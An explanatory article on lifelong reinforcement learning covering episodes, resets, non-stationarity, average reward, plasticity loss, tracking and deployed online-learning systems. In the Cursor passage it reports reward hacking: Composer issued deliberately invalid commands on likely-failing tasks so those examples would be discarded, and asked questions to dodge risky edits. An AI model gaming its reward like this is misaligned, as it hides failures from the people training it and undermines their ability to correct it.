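# Why lifelong reinforcement learning needs test worlds that never reset and keep changing

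## What are lifelong reinforcement learning, episodes and stationarity?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to collect reward. Researchers usually train the program, keep the best version and run it unchanged from then on. Lifelong reinforcement learning is the study of programs that must keep learning for as long as they act. "Continual" and "never-ending" mean nearly the same thing. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often use "lifelong" and "continual" interchangeably, though "lifelong" papers lean towards quick adaptation to new tasks and "continual" papers towards not forgetting old ones. Abel and colleagues (2023) formally define a problem as continual if the best agents never stop learning, and *Position* (2026), a paper on deployed systems, adopts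 this definition.

### Agents, worlds and policies

The learning program is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment, or world. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward, which is a single number. For a program that runs the cooling of a data centre, the observations are temperature readings, the actions are fan and pump settings, and the reward might be the electricity saved, minus a penalty whenever a server overheats. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions from what it has observed, and learning means changing that policy from experience. A frozen agent has its learning switched off, so it keeps acting on the same policy.

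The standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a). "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the world reached that state.

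Agents seldom see the whole state. A single frame of a video game shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) covers such cases by adding a set of possible observations and a function that turns the hidden state into what the agent sees. The agent then has to rely on its history. Atari agents often get the four most recent frames in place of the true state (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*), which is enough to tell where a ball is heading.

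### Episodes and how they end

An episode is a stretch of interaction that ends in a restart, such as one game of Breakout or one attempt by a simulated robot to walk. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the field's standard software interface, which runs episodes with two commands. The *step* command carries out one action and moves the world forward, while *reset* puts the world into a starting state, whatever the agent did before.

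An episode usually ends in termination or truncation, followed by a reset. Termination means the world has reached a state that ends the task, such as a lost game or a fallen robot. Truncation means time ran out while the task could have gone on. A reset returns the world to a starting state.

Whether an ending is a termination or a truncation changes what the agent ought to learn. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race over a set number of laps. If the finish line terminates the task, a car that would crash just beyond the line loses nothing by it. If the finish line is only where the recording stops, the agent should drive as though the race went on. In the learning rule the difference is a single term. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state, meaning the future reward the agent can expect from there, by nudging the estimate towards a target:

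r + γv(s′)

Here r is the reward just received, v(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. After a termination no more rewards follow, so the target is r alone, but after a truncation the target must still include γv(s′).

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) showed how much this affects what an agent learns, using Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by moving forward. An agent that could see how much time remained learned to throw itself forward as time ran out, which they call a "photo finish". Another agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps, but kept the second term at every timeout. It learned to hop for at least a million steps.

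Termination, truncation and reset usually occur together, but they don't have to. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, normally has no state that ends the task, and *Learning to Locomote* (2020) gives a limit of 1,000 steps as its only stopping point. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) separates them further. In its version of Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target, the target jumps to a new place every 50 steps and the arm stays where it was, so the goal changes without a reset. In its walking tasks, a robot that falls does go back to the start, but it loses 10 points and the rewards after the fall still count, so the reset doesn't end the task.

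Wan and colleagues call all of these tasks "continuing". "Non-episodic" is a narrower term, meaning one uninterrupted life in which no restart erases the effects of the agent's earlier actions.

### Adding up reward in a life without end

In an episodic task the goal is easy to state: collect as much reward as possible before the episode ends. In an endless life the total can grow without limit, and a good life and a mediocre one may both add up to infinity. The common remedy is to discount later rewards. The discounted return from step t is

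Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps further off counts for about 37 percent of its face value, and one a thousand steps further off for less than a twenty-thousandth.

The alternative is the average reward of a policy π, which is the reward per step over an ever longer run:

r(π) = lim (h → ∞) of (1/h) · E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₕ]

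E stands for the expected value when the agent follows π. Rewards count the same here whenever they come.

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that average reward is the right goal for endless tasks. One of its examples is a world with a single choice. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right gives a reward of 2 on the fifth step. Suppose both routes return to the choice after five steps. Going right then averages 0.4 per step, and going left averages 0.2. An agent that discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step will still go left unless 2γ⁴ is greater than 1, which requires a γ above roughly 0.84. The best behaviour therefore depends on the discount factor.

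Naik and colleagues argue that choosing a large enough γ is difficult because how large it must be depends on how long actions take to have consequences in that particular world, which nobody knows beforehand. Most algorithms that learn discounted values also become unstable as γ approaches 1. Their deeper objection concerns worlds so big that a neural network can represent only some of the possible policies. One policy may then have the higher discounted value in some states and a rival policy in others, and discounting alone doesn't determine which is better overall. Comparing them at the starting state would settle it, but an agent with an endless life may never see that state again. Weighting each state's value by how often the policy visits that state would also settle it, but the weighted sum is r(π)/(1 − γ), which is the average reward multiplied by a constant, so γ doesn't affect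 the ranking.

*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) observes that most leading algorithms still optimise the discounted sum, while researchers mostly judge them by total or average reward.

The average also has weaknesses. It assumes a long-run value that doesn't depend on where the agent started, but no such value may exist if the agent can get permanently stuck or if the rules keep changing. No finite number of steps affects the long-run average, so an agent can waste its first million steps without lowering it. Experimenters therefore often plot a reward rate, which is the reward per step over a moving window. Wan and colleagues used a window of the last 10,000 steps.

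### What it means for a world to change

A world is stationary if the same action in the same state always has the same odds of the same results. It is non-stationary if those odds, the rewards, or the agent's observations of a given state change over time. In the data centre, a pump wearing out changes the dynamics, a rise in the price of electricity changes the reward for a given setting, and a drifting sensor changes the observations.

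In *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020) classify change more formally, by which parts of the problem change, how they change and what drives the change. Change is abrupt if the world stays fixed between jumps, and gradual if there is a limit on how far anything can move in a given time. Some such structure is necessary, because a world that changed arbitrarily would give the agent no consistent signal to learn from. Change is passive if it happens regardless of what the agent does, as with the weather, active if it depends on the agent's actions, and hybrid if it has some of both. A trading program whose rivals adapt to its bids faces active change.

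An environment can seem to change when its rules are fixed but depend on something the agent can't observe. Khetarpal and colleagues describe an agent that drives a taxi and meets different traffic and demand in the morning rush, at lunchtime and in the evening. If the agent has no clock, the rules of the city seem to shift several times a day, but they are fixed once the hour is part of the state. Any MDP whose rewards and transitions vary with time can likewise be turned into a stationary POMDP by adding the time to the state and hiding it from the agent. Treating time as part of the state helps with the taxi because rush hours recur. It helps much less when the pattern never repeats, because an agent with only one lifetime experiences each moment once.

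Resets can create a similar illusion. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an exhausted resource that reappears after a reset the agent wasn't told about. The rules are stable, but they look inconsistent to the agent.

An agent in a changing world may do best by tracking, which means continually adjusting to current conditions instead of settling on one final solution. The big world hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it can represent. If this is true, an agent would always have more to learn, even in a world that never changed.

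### Two independent properties

"Non-episodic" is about restarts and "non-stationary" is about rules, and a world can have either property without the other.

| | Rules stay fixed | Rules change |
|---|---|---|
| **World restarts** | Ordinary Atari: one game, over and over | Atari with game switching |
| **World never restarts** | A simulated swimmer that nobody resets | An endless world whose rewards shift |

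In standard Atari research, an agent plays a single game that restarts whenever it ends and whose mechanics never change. Abbas and colleagues made this setting non-stationary by switching to a different game every 20 million frames while the agent kept its network and stored experience. Changing a benchmark this way, by replacing one ordinary task with another at set times, is called task switching. Each game still restarts when it ends, which erases the consequences of the agent's mistakes.

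The swimmer is a chain of links that has to wriggle forward through a fluid. *Jelly Bean World* (Platanios, Saparov and Mitchell, 2020) lists it as non-episodic. Strictly, that is true only if the experimenter removes the time limit that Gymnasium sets by default, as Wan and colleagues did. Their swimmer has to deal with the results of everything it does, but the physics stay the same, so an agent that found a good stroke could in principle stop learning. The fourth cell, for worlds that never reset and keep changing, needs an environment built for the purpose. Jelly Bean World, an endless grid of items to collect or avoid, was an early one.

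Abbas and colleagues call even a single Atari game "inherently non-stationary" because the agent sees different data as its policy improves, although the game itself doesn't change. Meinert and colleagues separate three conditions that people associate with lifelong learning: the agent gets no labels or signals marking where one task stops and another starts, there are no resets, and the agent learns while it acts. None of these conditions implies the other two.

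### Three algorithms and two ways to fail

Much of the experimental work relies on a few standard algorithms.

- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network on stored experience to estimate the future reward of each available action, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy directly, in small steps, using fresh experience from the current policy.
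- SAC (soft actor-critic) learns a policy and value estimates together from stored experience, with a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied.

Lifelong learning can make such algorithms fail in two ways. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities because of later learning. Loss of plasticity is the gradual decline of a network's ability to learn new things. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) found that loss of plasticity is pervasive in the family of methods that includes PPO when the task changes. Suppose an agent plays the game Alien, then nine other games, then Alien again. If its score starts near the bottom but climbs as fast and as high as the first time, the agent has forgotten the game but can still learn. If its score climbs more slowly and levels off lower than the first time, the agent has lost plasticity.

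It is easy to prevent either forgetting or failure to learn if the other doesn't matter. For example, freezing an agent stops it from forgetting but also from learning. Not all forgetting is a fault, however. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of people who learned tennis young and play badly decades later because they haven't practised, and they doubt that a lifelong agent must stay good at everything it has ever done.

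### Where the idea came from

The idea dates from the 1990s. Mark Ring wrote a doctoral thesis on continual learning in reinforcement environments in 1994. Ring described continual learning as open-ended development, in which an agent builds increasingly complex behaviour from skills it already has. According to Pan and colleagues, the first continual-learning agent was CHILD, which Ring described in a 1997 article. In work from the same years, including a 1996 book on lifelong learning, Sebastian Thrun emphasised carrying knowledge over from one problem to the next.

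In 2010 Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University presented NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, a program that read web pages day after day and added what it found to a store of facts. Ten years later Platanios and colleagues, Mitchell among them, called it the only large-scale case study of never-ending learning. They also explained that the internet is poorly suited to experiments because a researcher can't easily isolate one feature of it, or change the program and run the experiment again under the same conditions. Researchers need to be able to start an experiment over, even if the learner is never reset during it.

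By 2018, reinforcement learning had many test environments, but few suited lifelong learners. In *Environments for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal, Chandar and colleagues (2018) reviewed the available simulators, mostly of household interiors, and made four recommendations. A test world should offer tasks of graded difficulty, with the harder ones combining skills from the easier ones. Experimenters should be able to add and remove objects easily. The tasks should require both short-term and long-term planning, and old tasks should return from time to time to test for forgetting. The recommendations don't include a world without resets, and House3D, one of the simulators reviewed, runs in episodes. In 2020, Platanios and colleagues put "non-episodic" and "non-stationary" first in their own list of requirements.

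## Why test agents in a world that keeps changing?

If a world is a fixed MDP with finitely many states and actions, it has at least one optimal policy, meaning that no other policy does better from any starting state. An agent that can represent and find such a policy has nothing more to gain from learning. From then on, an agent that stops learning and one that continues can earn the same reward, so we can't tell from their scores whether the ability to keep learning is useful. The agent that stops may even earn more, because a learner usually keeps trying actions that look worse, in case its estimates are wrong, and most of these trials reduce its reward.

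*Position*, by Parnian Behdin, Kevin Roice and Golnaz Mesbahi, includes a small experiment on this point. The agent has to swing up a hinged rod and hold it upright. It learned throughout a single run of 250,000 steps without resets, and every 30,000 steps the experimenters copied its policy and ran the copy with learning switched off. With an ordinary hinge, the later copies did as well as the learner. The experimenters then gradually increased the hinge's friction, as if it were rusting. Copies made early, when friction was lower, didn't push hard enough and their performance declined, while the learner stayed close to optimal. The pattern held over 30 runs, though tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

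### A world with two berries

A simpler world makes it possible to calculate what continued learning is worth. Suppose an agent eats one berry per step, either red or blue. One colour is worth +1 and the other −1, and the two swap values every N steps. An agent that always eats red is right half the time, so it averages 0. Now take a learner that needs L steps after each swap to change its habits. It loses 1 on each of those L steps and gains 1 on each of the other N − L, so its average reward is

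((N − L) − L) / N = 1 − 2L/N

With N = 1,000 and L = 100, the average is 0.8. The learner's advantage over the fixed choice disappears at L = N/2, and a slower learner would do better not to learn. At L = 600, for example, it averages −0.2.

The formula also shows that the pace of change matters in a test world. If the berries swap every million steps, the learner with L = 100 averages 0.9998 and one that takes ten times as long to adjust averages 0.998, so the test hardly separates good learners from poor ones. If the berries swap every 150 steps, the learner with L = 100 averages −0.33, which is worse than an agent that has stopped learning.

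### When does a problem require endless learning?

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) explain what it means to say that the best agents never stop learning. They treat an agent as a function from its whole history of actions and observations to its next action. To decide whether an agent has stopped learning, they compare it with a set of reference policies called a basis. For a neural network, the basis might contain every possible setting of the weights, and learning then means moving from one setting to another.

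An agent reaches the basis if, after some possible history, it behaves exactly like one member of the basis for ever. In symbols, agent λ reaches basis B if there is a possible history h and a member b of B such that

λ(hh′) = b(hh′) for every possible continuation h′

A problem is continual if none of its best agents ever reaches the basis. The best agents are those that score highest, among the agents the designer allows, on the designer's chosen measure of performance.

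In the berry world, the basis might contain two policies, "always eat red" and "always eat blue". If the designer allows any way of switching between them, the best agents switch at every swap forever, and the problem is continual. If the basis also contains the optimal policy, "start with the good colour and change every N steps", an agent can settle on it, so the problem is no longer continual, although nothing about the berries has changed. The set of allowed agents also affects whether the problem is continual. If the only alternative to the two fixed choices is the slow learner that averages −0.2, the best agents never change colour, and again the problem isn't continual.

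Abel and colleagues prove that changing the basis can turn any continual problem into one that isn't continual, except when the designer allows no agents beyond the basis and the best agents. They give two reasons why the definition is still meaningful. They conjecture that any definition of continual learning will depend on some arbitrary point of reference, and they argue that in practice the basis isn't arbitrary, because designers can only build networks of a certain size and train them with certain methods. The second reason is more persuasive, but it implies that whether a test world requires endless learning depends on both the world and the agents people can build for it. A world that requires endless learning from one generation of agents may not require it from the next.

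In Abel and colleagues' own experiment, an agent moved through a grid whose walls and rewards switched at random among ten layouts, on average once every 1,000 steps. It used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the future reward of each action in each place and corrects the estimate after every step. One version always corrected by a tenth of the error, while another made smaller and smaller corrections until it in effect stopped learning. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more reward. Abel and colleagues call this unsurprising, and it follows almost directly from their choice of basis, which contained only policies based on the agent's current place on the grid. That place doesn't reveal the layout, so no single policy in the basis could suit all ten.

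### Could a frozen agent with a memory do as well?

The main objection to test worlds that change is that the change can be described as hidden state, just as the hour of the day is hidden from the taxi without a clock. In the berry world, the hidden state is which colour is good and how many steps have passed since the last swap. A fixed policy that uses the agent's history may therefore do very well without further learning.

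Such a policy is easy to write down. An agent that remembers the schedule needs ten binary digits to count to 1,000 and one more to remember which colour is good. It can use less memory by eating the same colour again after a good berry and the other colour after a bad one. This rule makes one mistake per swap, and it works equally well if the swaps come at irregular times, provided they are as far apart on average.

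| Agent | Does its policy change? | Average reward with N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always eats red | No | 0 |
| Learner that needs 100 steps to adjust | Yes | 0.8 |
| Switches colour after a bad berry | No | 0.998 |
| Remembers the schedule | No | Approaches 1 |

Both frozen agents with a memory beat the learner. The berry world therefore separates learners from frozen agents only if the frozen agents have no memory. A researcher who compared the learner only with "always eats red" would overstate the value of learning.

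The rusting pendulum is open to the same criticism. Friction is a single hidden number, and an agent could estimate it from how the rod responds to a push. A frozen policy that was trained on many levels of friction and can remember its recent pushes might cope with the rust. Roboticists do something similar when they train robots in simulators with randomly varied physics. *Position* replies that such training is a useful start but is limited by the range of conditions it covers. The frozen policies in its pendulum experiment had neither the memory nor the varied training, so the experiment doesn't test this reply.

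Large language models make the objection more pressing because they adapt to earlier text in a conversation, even though their weights usually stay fixed during use. *Position* accepts that this can count as a form of continual learning, with the text in the model's context serving as its changing memory. The paper leaves open whether a limited context is enough for an agent to explore and to work out which past actions led to which rewards.

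Part of the disagreement is about words. The rule of switching after a bad berry is a frozen policy, because its instructions never change. But Abel and colleagues' definition counts it as a continual learner when the basis is "always red" and "always blue", because it never settles on either. Conversely, a neural network that updates its weights after every step follows a fixed procedure, and its weights are one more form of memory. The practical question is whether an agent's memory after training is large enough, and updated in the right way, for whatever it meets later.

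### Agents that are smaller than their worlds

The usual reply to the objection is that real agents don't have enough memory. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of berry, and each changes value at its own irregular times. Storing the latest value of every kind takes 1,000 bits, and tracking each kind's separate schedule would take many more. An agent with room for only 50 kinds has to store the values that matter where it is now and overwrite them as it moves on.

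In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton stated the big world hypothesis, which holds that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" (quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Faster computers don't necessarily close the gap, because the world grows more complex at the same time. For instance, a trading program with a bigger computer may face rivals with bigger computers. An agent much smaller than its environment has to keep choosing what to remember and what to forget.

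Sutton had already argued that small agents should keep learning even in worlds that don't change. Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, showed that an agent that tracks current conditions can outperform any agent that converges on a single solution, although the problem itself is stationary. Their simplest example is a world of black and white regions. Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, gives detailed results for a world of this kind, with ten black places in a row and ten white ones. The agent wanders at random from place to place, and now and then looks at the colour of the place it is in. Before each look it has to predict the probability of seeing black. It can't tell where it is, and it has one adjustable number, w, from which it calculates its prediction:

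y = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

After each look, the agent adds α(s − y) to w, where s is 1 for black and 0 for white, and α, the step size, sets how strongly the agent reacts. Suppose α is 4 and w starts at 0, so the prediction is 0.5. The prediction rises to 0.88 after the agent sees black once and to 0.92 after it sees black again. If the agent then crosses the border and sees white, the prediction falls to 0.23.

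If the agent had to settle on one value of w, the best it could do would be to predict 0.5 for ever, because half the places are black. Koop scored the predictions with a standard measure of error on which this constant answer costs 0.69. The results for tracking depended on how often the agent looked:

| Chance of looking at each step | Error of the best constant prediction | Lowest error with tracking |
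|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 50 percent | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| 20 percent | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Tracking works here because neighbouring places usually have the same colour, so the last colour the agent saw is a good guide to the next. It also needs a suitable step size. With a very small step size, the agent's prediction barely moved from 0.5. A very large one made the prediction favour one colour so strongly that it took many looks to change, and the agent did worse than the constant answer.

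The example shows why the argument about fixed worlds needs the words "able to represent". The map of black and white never changes, but an agent with a single number can't represent it. Koop notes that an agent with enough memory to model the whole world could solve the problem completely. A frozen agent that remembered the last colour it saw would also do far better than the constant answer. The tracking agent uses w as that memory.

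Koop ran a larger test in Go, a game with fixed rules and no hidden information. The agents played on a five-by-five board and judged positions by small patterns of stones. One agent learned from 250,000 games against itself and then kept its judgements fixed. Its opponent, the tracking agent, began each game knowing nothing, but before every move it played 10,000 practice games from the current position to learn what mattered in that game. The tracking agent won 62.5 percent of 200 games when both agents could see only single points, 80.5 percent with patterns of up to two by two points and 86.5 percent with patterns of up to three by three. It also used less than half the computing time.

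Richer patterns increased the tracking agent's lead, though they should have reduced it if tracking only made up for a poor representation. Koop found this slightly surprising, and suggested that with single points alone even the tracking agent may be unable to tell which moves are best. The richer agents were still far too small to represent every position, so the result doesn't show what would happen without that limit. The tracking agent also had a perfect simulator of the game to practise in, which an agent in an unfamiliar world does not have. Later results that Silver shared with Koop suggest that long-term knowledge and knowledge from the current game work best together. Against GnuGo, a standard Go program, at its weakest setting, an agent with only long-term knowledge won 5 percent of games, one with only knowledge from the current game won 18 percent, and one with both won 32 percent.

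Sutton and colleagues also tested a method that adjusts the step size automatically, a simple form of learning how to learn. It had a large long-term effect in the black-and-white world but a small one on a comparable problem where the agent could converge. A better way of learning only gets an agent that can converge to its final answer sooner, whereas an agent that has to keep adjusting benefits for as long as it acts.

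### How big does the world have to be?

The reply based on limited capacity depends on the size of the agent relative to its world. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020), a theoretical paper, studies decision makers with limited memory as both their memory and the number of possible states of the world grow. If memory grows fast enough relative to the number of states, the loss from bad decisions shrinks to zero; otherwise, the decision maker ends up ignoring almost all the states. Whether more memory makes an agent's task easier therefore depends on how fast its world grows.

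*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. Nobody has settled which one describes the real world. Under the Platonic hypothesis, fewer solutions remain possible as larger models take on more tasks, so the models should converge on the process that generates reality. An agent trained in a simulator built on such a model could then act in the real world without further training. It would still need current facts as well as general laws. For example, an agent that knows exactly how berries change value can't tell which one is good today unless it can remember or work out what has happened since.

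The reply holds for a test world if the hidden facts are too many for the agent to store, are too hard for it to infer, or change in ways that its training didn't prepare it for. It fails if a few hidden facts change in familiar ways, as in the berry world, where eleven bits of memory are enough for nearly perfect play and more memory doesn't help. *Position* recommends a world in which an agent of any finite size would have to keep learning and extra capacity is always useful. It takes the idea from *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), which criticises existing artificial environments for changing in unnatural ways and for failing to represent a small agent in a big world.

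A researcher can also create the mismatch by shrinking the agent, as Koop did. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* objects that such explicit limits can be ad hoc and may prevent researchers from benefiting from larger agents. It proposes making the agent part of the world, which constrains the agent whatever its capacity. Changing the world is a more familiar way to leave a capable agent something to learn, but the changes must add more than the agent can easily remember.

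### What changes after an agent goes to work?

A changing test world is useful only if agents meet similar changes in practice. *Position* identifies four sources of change after deployment. An agent's own actions alter its surroundings, as when a recommendation system shifts its users' tastes. Outside forces such as the seasons, hardware wear or new regulations also alter them. The people in charge may revise the goal, and therefore the reward. Finally, the agent keeps meeting situations its training didn't cover, including rare disasters it may have treated as impossible.

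Not all of these require the rules of the world to change. A large enough world will keep producing new situations even if its rules are fixed, and users' tastes may respond to recommendations according to fixed rules that the agent can't observe. The list therefore supports testing agents in large worlds with lasting consequences as much as in worlds with changing rules.

*Position* limits its claim to what it calls measurable deployment, where the agent is too limited to reach an optimal policy but still receives a usable reward signal while deployed. A home robot vacuum might not qualify because it gets only occasional feedback. The paper's counterexample is checkers, which Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved in 2007. *Position* points out that further learning would not improve their program's win rate. This may not hold against a fallible opponent, since perfect play guarantees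 only a draw and a program that studied the opponent's habits might win more often. But if the goal is never to lose, the program has nothing more to learn.

Lyft's ride-matching system is one of the paper's main examples of a system that does keep learning. Every few seconds, the ride-hailing company matches waiting riders with available drivers. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, which estimates how much a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn, and prioritises matches that leave drivers where they will be needed. After each match, it moves the estimate for the driver's current situation slightly towards the usual target, here r + γᵈv(s′), where r is the fare, d is the length of the trip and v(s′) is the estimate for the driver's situation at the destination, s′.

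The estimates followed the city's daily and weekly patterns, but they also rose in Miami around New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and later returned to normal. Earlier systems at other companies learned from historical data and might then keep the same estimates for a week or so.

Lyft tested the system in 2021 by switching it on and off in all its regions. It couldn't assign half the riders to each method, because both groups would have drawn on the same drivers. During the hours with the new system, 13 percent fewer requests went without a driver and riders cancelled 3 percent less often. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. *Position* credits these gains to the system's ability to adapt while in use. But during the "off" hours Lyft used matching without reinforcement learning, not a frozen copy of the learned estimates. The experiment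 therefore measures the combined value of looking ahead and continuing to learn, and doesn't show how much of the gain would have remained if learning had stopped. Azagirre and colleagues began the project during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a remembered weekly timetable would have been little help because demand collapsed and then recovered unevenly.

The other main example is Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

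0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so the company releases each new version to users, collects their responses and trains again. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. That works out to about the same number of accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and far fewer unwanted ones. This comparison with the previous model shows that learning from users' responses improved the tool, but not how quickly the improved model would have gone out of date if Cursor had frozen it.

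Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks, and released new versions as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users kept 2.28 percent more of its edits and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. They also describe how the model exploited flaws in its rewards while learning from real use. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid a negative reward by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point it learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions instead. Cursor corrected the rewards in both cases, and it tests each new version before release.

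Neither company has published a comparison of its live learner with a frozen copy running beside it. Such a comparison would be hard to run at Lyft, where each switch between methods took two to three hours to show its full effect and every test affected real riders. In a simulated world, an experimenter can copy an agent at any moment, switch off learning in the copy and run both under the same conditions. To answer the objection about hidden state, the frozen copy should also have a memory and should have been trained on changes like those it will face in the test.

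## What do resets do for a learning agent, and what happens without them?

Suppose a robot arm is learning to put a cup on a shelf. After each attempt, someone puts the cup back on the table and the arm back in its starting position. This reset frees the arm if it has jammed against the wall, and it keeps the arm and cup near positions the robot has already practised with. It gives the robot many independent attempts at the same problem. It also marks where each attempt ended, which affects how the robot values its actions. Finally, it undoes the results of mistakes, since a cup on the floor returns to the table without the robot having to pick it up.

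Simulators usually do all of this with one command, so an experiment that removes resets can't show which of these jobs mattered. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, notes that how episode boundaries are handled determines which experiences an agent stores, how it computes its value targets and when it gets moved. It also notes that researchers have studied this far less than policies or rewards.

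### How much worse do agents do without resets?

Wan and colleagues removed the resets from five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Swimmer and Ant have to move forward, HumanoidStandup has to get up from the floor, Reacher has to touch a target, and Pusher has to push an object to a target. They gave Ant's legs a wider range of motion so that it could right itself after flipping over. Besides SAC and PPO, they tested DDPG, which learns a policy that picks one action for each state, and TD3, a refinement of DDPG that keeps two value estimates and uses the lower one. They ran each algorithm ten times on each task, for 3 million steps per run.

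All four algorithms learned Pusher reasonably well in most runs. In Reacher, TD3 and SAC usually succeeded, PPO usually missed the targets, and DDPG learned a decent policy and then collapsed in half its runs. No algorithm learned a reasonable policy in most runs of Swimmer, HumanoidStandup or Ant.

To find out whether the missing resets were to blame, Wan and colleagues added random ones. At every step, the world returned to a starting state with a probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001, which means every 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps on average. The rewards and the physics stayed the same. They took the best result of the three and compared it with the result without resets:

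improvement = (r_resets − r_random) / (r_none − r_random) − 1

Here r_resets and r_none are the final reward rates with and without resets, and r_random is the reward rate of an agent that acts at random.

| Improvement with random resets (percent) | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 370 | 465 | 1,384 | 9 |
| HumanoidStandup | 35 | 47 | 201 | 13 |
| Reacher | – | 1 | 5 | 3 |
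| Pusher | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ant | 37 | 46 | 150 | 34 |

DDPG has no figure for Reacher because without resets it did worse than random actions, which makes the formula meaningless. SAC's 1,384 percent on Swimmer means its margin over random actions was almost 15 times as large with resets. The figure is so high partly because SAC learned very little without resets, and dividing by a small margin inflates the percentage. Taking the best of three reset rates also favours resets. And because r_resets is the reward rate in a world with resets, it may include reward an agent earned only because a reset had just rescued it.

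Even so, resets helped greatly in three tasks and hardly at all in Reacher and Pusher. One likely reason is that Reacher's target jumps every 50 steps and Pusher's object every 100, whatever the agent does, so the agent keeps facing new problems without a reset.

### Stuck in one place or lost in a huge one

To see where the agents had spent their time in HumanoidStandup, Wan and colleagues plotted the height and tilt of the robot's torso over the first million steps of a DDPG run. Without resets, the points gathered in one small region close to the floor, where rewards are low. The robot could in principle reach any other position from there, but it explored too little to find out how, and it took a random reset to move it out.

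Swimmer had almost the opposite problem. In a TD3 run without resets, the angle of the front link drifted from 0 to about −50 radians, or eight full turns, whereas resets kept it near zero. A swimmer that has turned eight times is in the same posture as one that hasn't turned at all, but its network receives an angle it hasn't been trained on. The agent kept exploring larger and larger angles and never settled on a good stroke.

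To test this explanation, they converted each angle the agent observed to an equivalent one within a single turn, without changing the physics. Without resets, DDPG improved by 1,608 percent over the original Swimmer, TD3 by 347 percent and SAC by 1,027 percent. DDPG gained more from this change than from random resets. Much of Swimmer's apparent need for resets therefore came from how the agent observed angles. This fix works for angles because they repeat, but a robot that keeps travelling further from home has no equivalent familiar position to use instead.

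### Why would an arm stop exploring?

Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, examined the problem of getting stuck in more detail. They changed Reacher so that the target moves only after the arm has reached it and nearly stopped there. Only these successes earn reward, 100 points each. They also limited how far the base joint can turn, as on a real robot. They trained SAC on this task for a million steps in each of ten runs, either resetting the arm to its starting position every 50 steps or never resetting it. The resets did not move the target.

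Without resets, most runs failed or learned much more slowly. Farrahi and Mahmood also measured the variance of the arm's state within each 1,000 steps of the first 200,000. It was far lower without resets, because the arm often stood still or pressed against its joint limit for long periods. In Wan and colleagues' Reacher, the reward depended on the arm's distance from a target that kept moving, so the arm still received useful information when it barely moved.

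Farrahi and Mahmood then separated SAC's two aims, high estimated value and varied actions (measured by their entropy). When the policy maximized only estimated value, the arm kept moving and reached targets if they replaced the value network with a new random one at every step, but it reached none in the second half of the run if they used one random network throughout. A policy that maximized only entropy also kept reaching targets, and it outperformed ordinary SAC for most settings. Their explanation is that the value network rates some actions much higher than others, and the policy commits to those actions for too long.

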